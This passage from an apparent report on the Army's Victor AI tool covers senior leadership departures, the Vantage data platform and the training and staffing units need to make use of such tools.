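Three senior Army officials left in the months around Victor's testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Gen. Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, in April without giving a reason. Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer, stepped down on May 1, and the Army began looking for a successor, according to Perez. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll had resigned by September 1 after repeated clashes with Hegseth, according to Michigan Public's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns after clashes with Defense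 Secretary Hegseth* (2026). Telle was acting secretary by October 12.

None of these accounts mentions Victor, and there is no public evidence that the departures delayed or changed it. The project had its first year's money before any of the three left, and it belongs to Combined Arms Command, several levels below them. Lt. Gen. Jim Isenhower led the command in the spring, according to the U.S. Army's *New Line of Departure app*. New leaders can change the Army's priorities, but their clearest chance to affect Victor would be when the contract comes up for renewal.

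Michigan Public also reported that the Pentagon had recently announced it was dismantling an Army drone unit in Europe that had been studying Ukraine's successes against Russia. The report doesn't connect this with Victor either, but Victor can't load what such a unit has learned unless someone archives it before the unit's members move on.

Units also need the time and people to use what they receive. *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reported in November that many are not built to do so. Army and industry speakers thought AI might help by moving intelligence faster between headquarters and the units below them. Victor could help similarly if it saves a small staff from reading forty reports. But somebody in the unit still has to check the answer, change the plan and write up what happened afterward, and Victor depends on those write-ups for new material.

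The Army has struggled to tell soldiers what tools they have. In February 2026 it held a competition to redesign the opening page of Vantage, its main data platform, partly to make the platform better known. Camden reported that the Army had ordered all its commands the year before to move their business and readiness data to Vantage, but many soldiers and leaders still did not know what it offered, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers across the Army compete in 'Vantage Edge'* (2026). In April the Army opened a data operations center to connect commanders with its data, according to DVIDS's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026).

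Victor has an advantage over Vantage because a soldier can ask it a question without first learning which dashboard to open. Soldiers will still need some training on Victor, at least to learn what an unvalidated post is. Reese told the same conference that the Army was rapidly trying to build classes on new command software before units received it, and that everyone would get some version of that software within about 30 months. Training on Victor will have to compete with those classes for the same hours.
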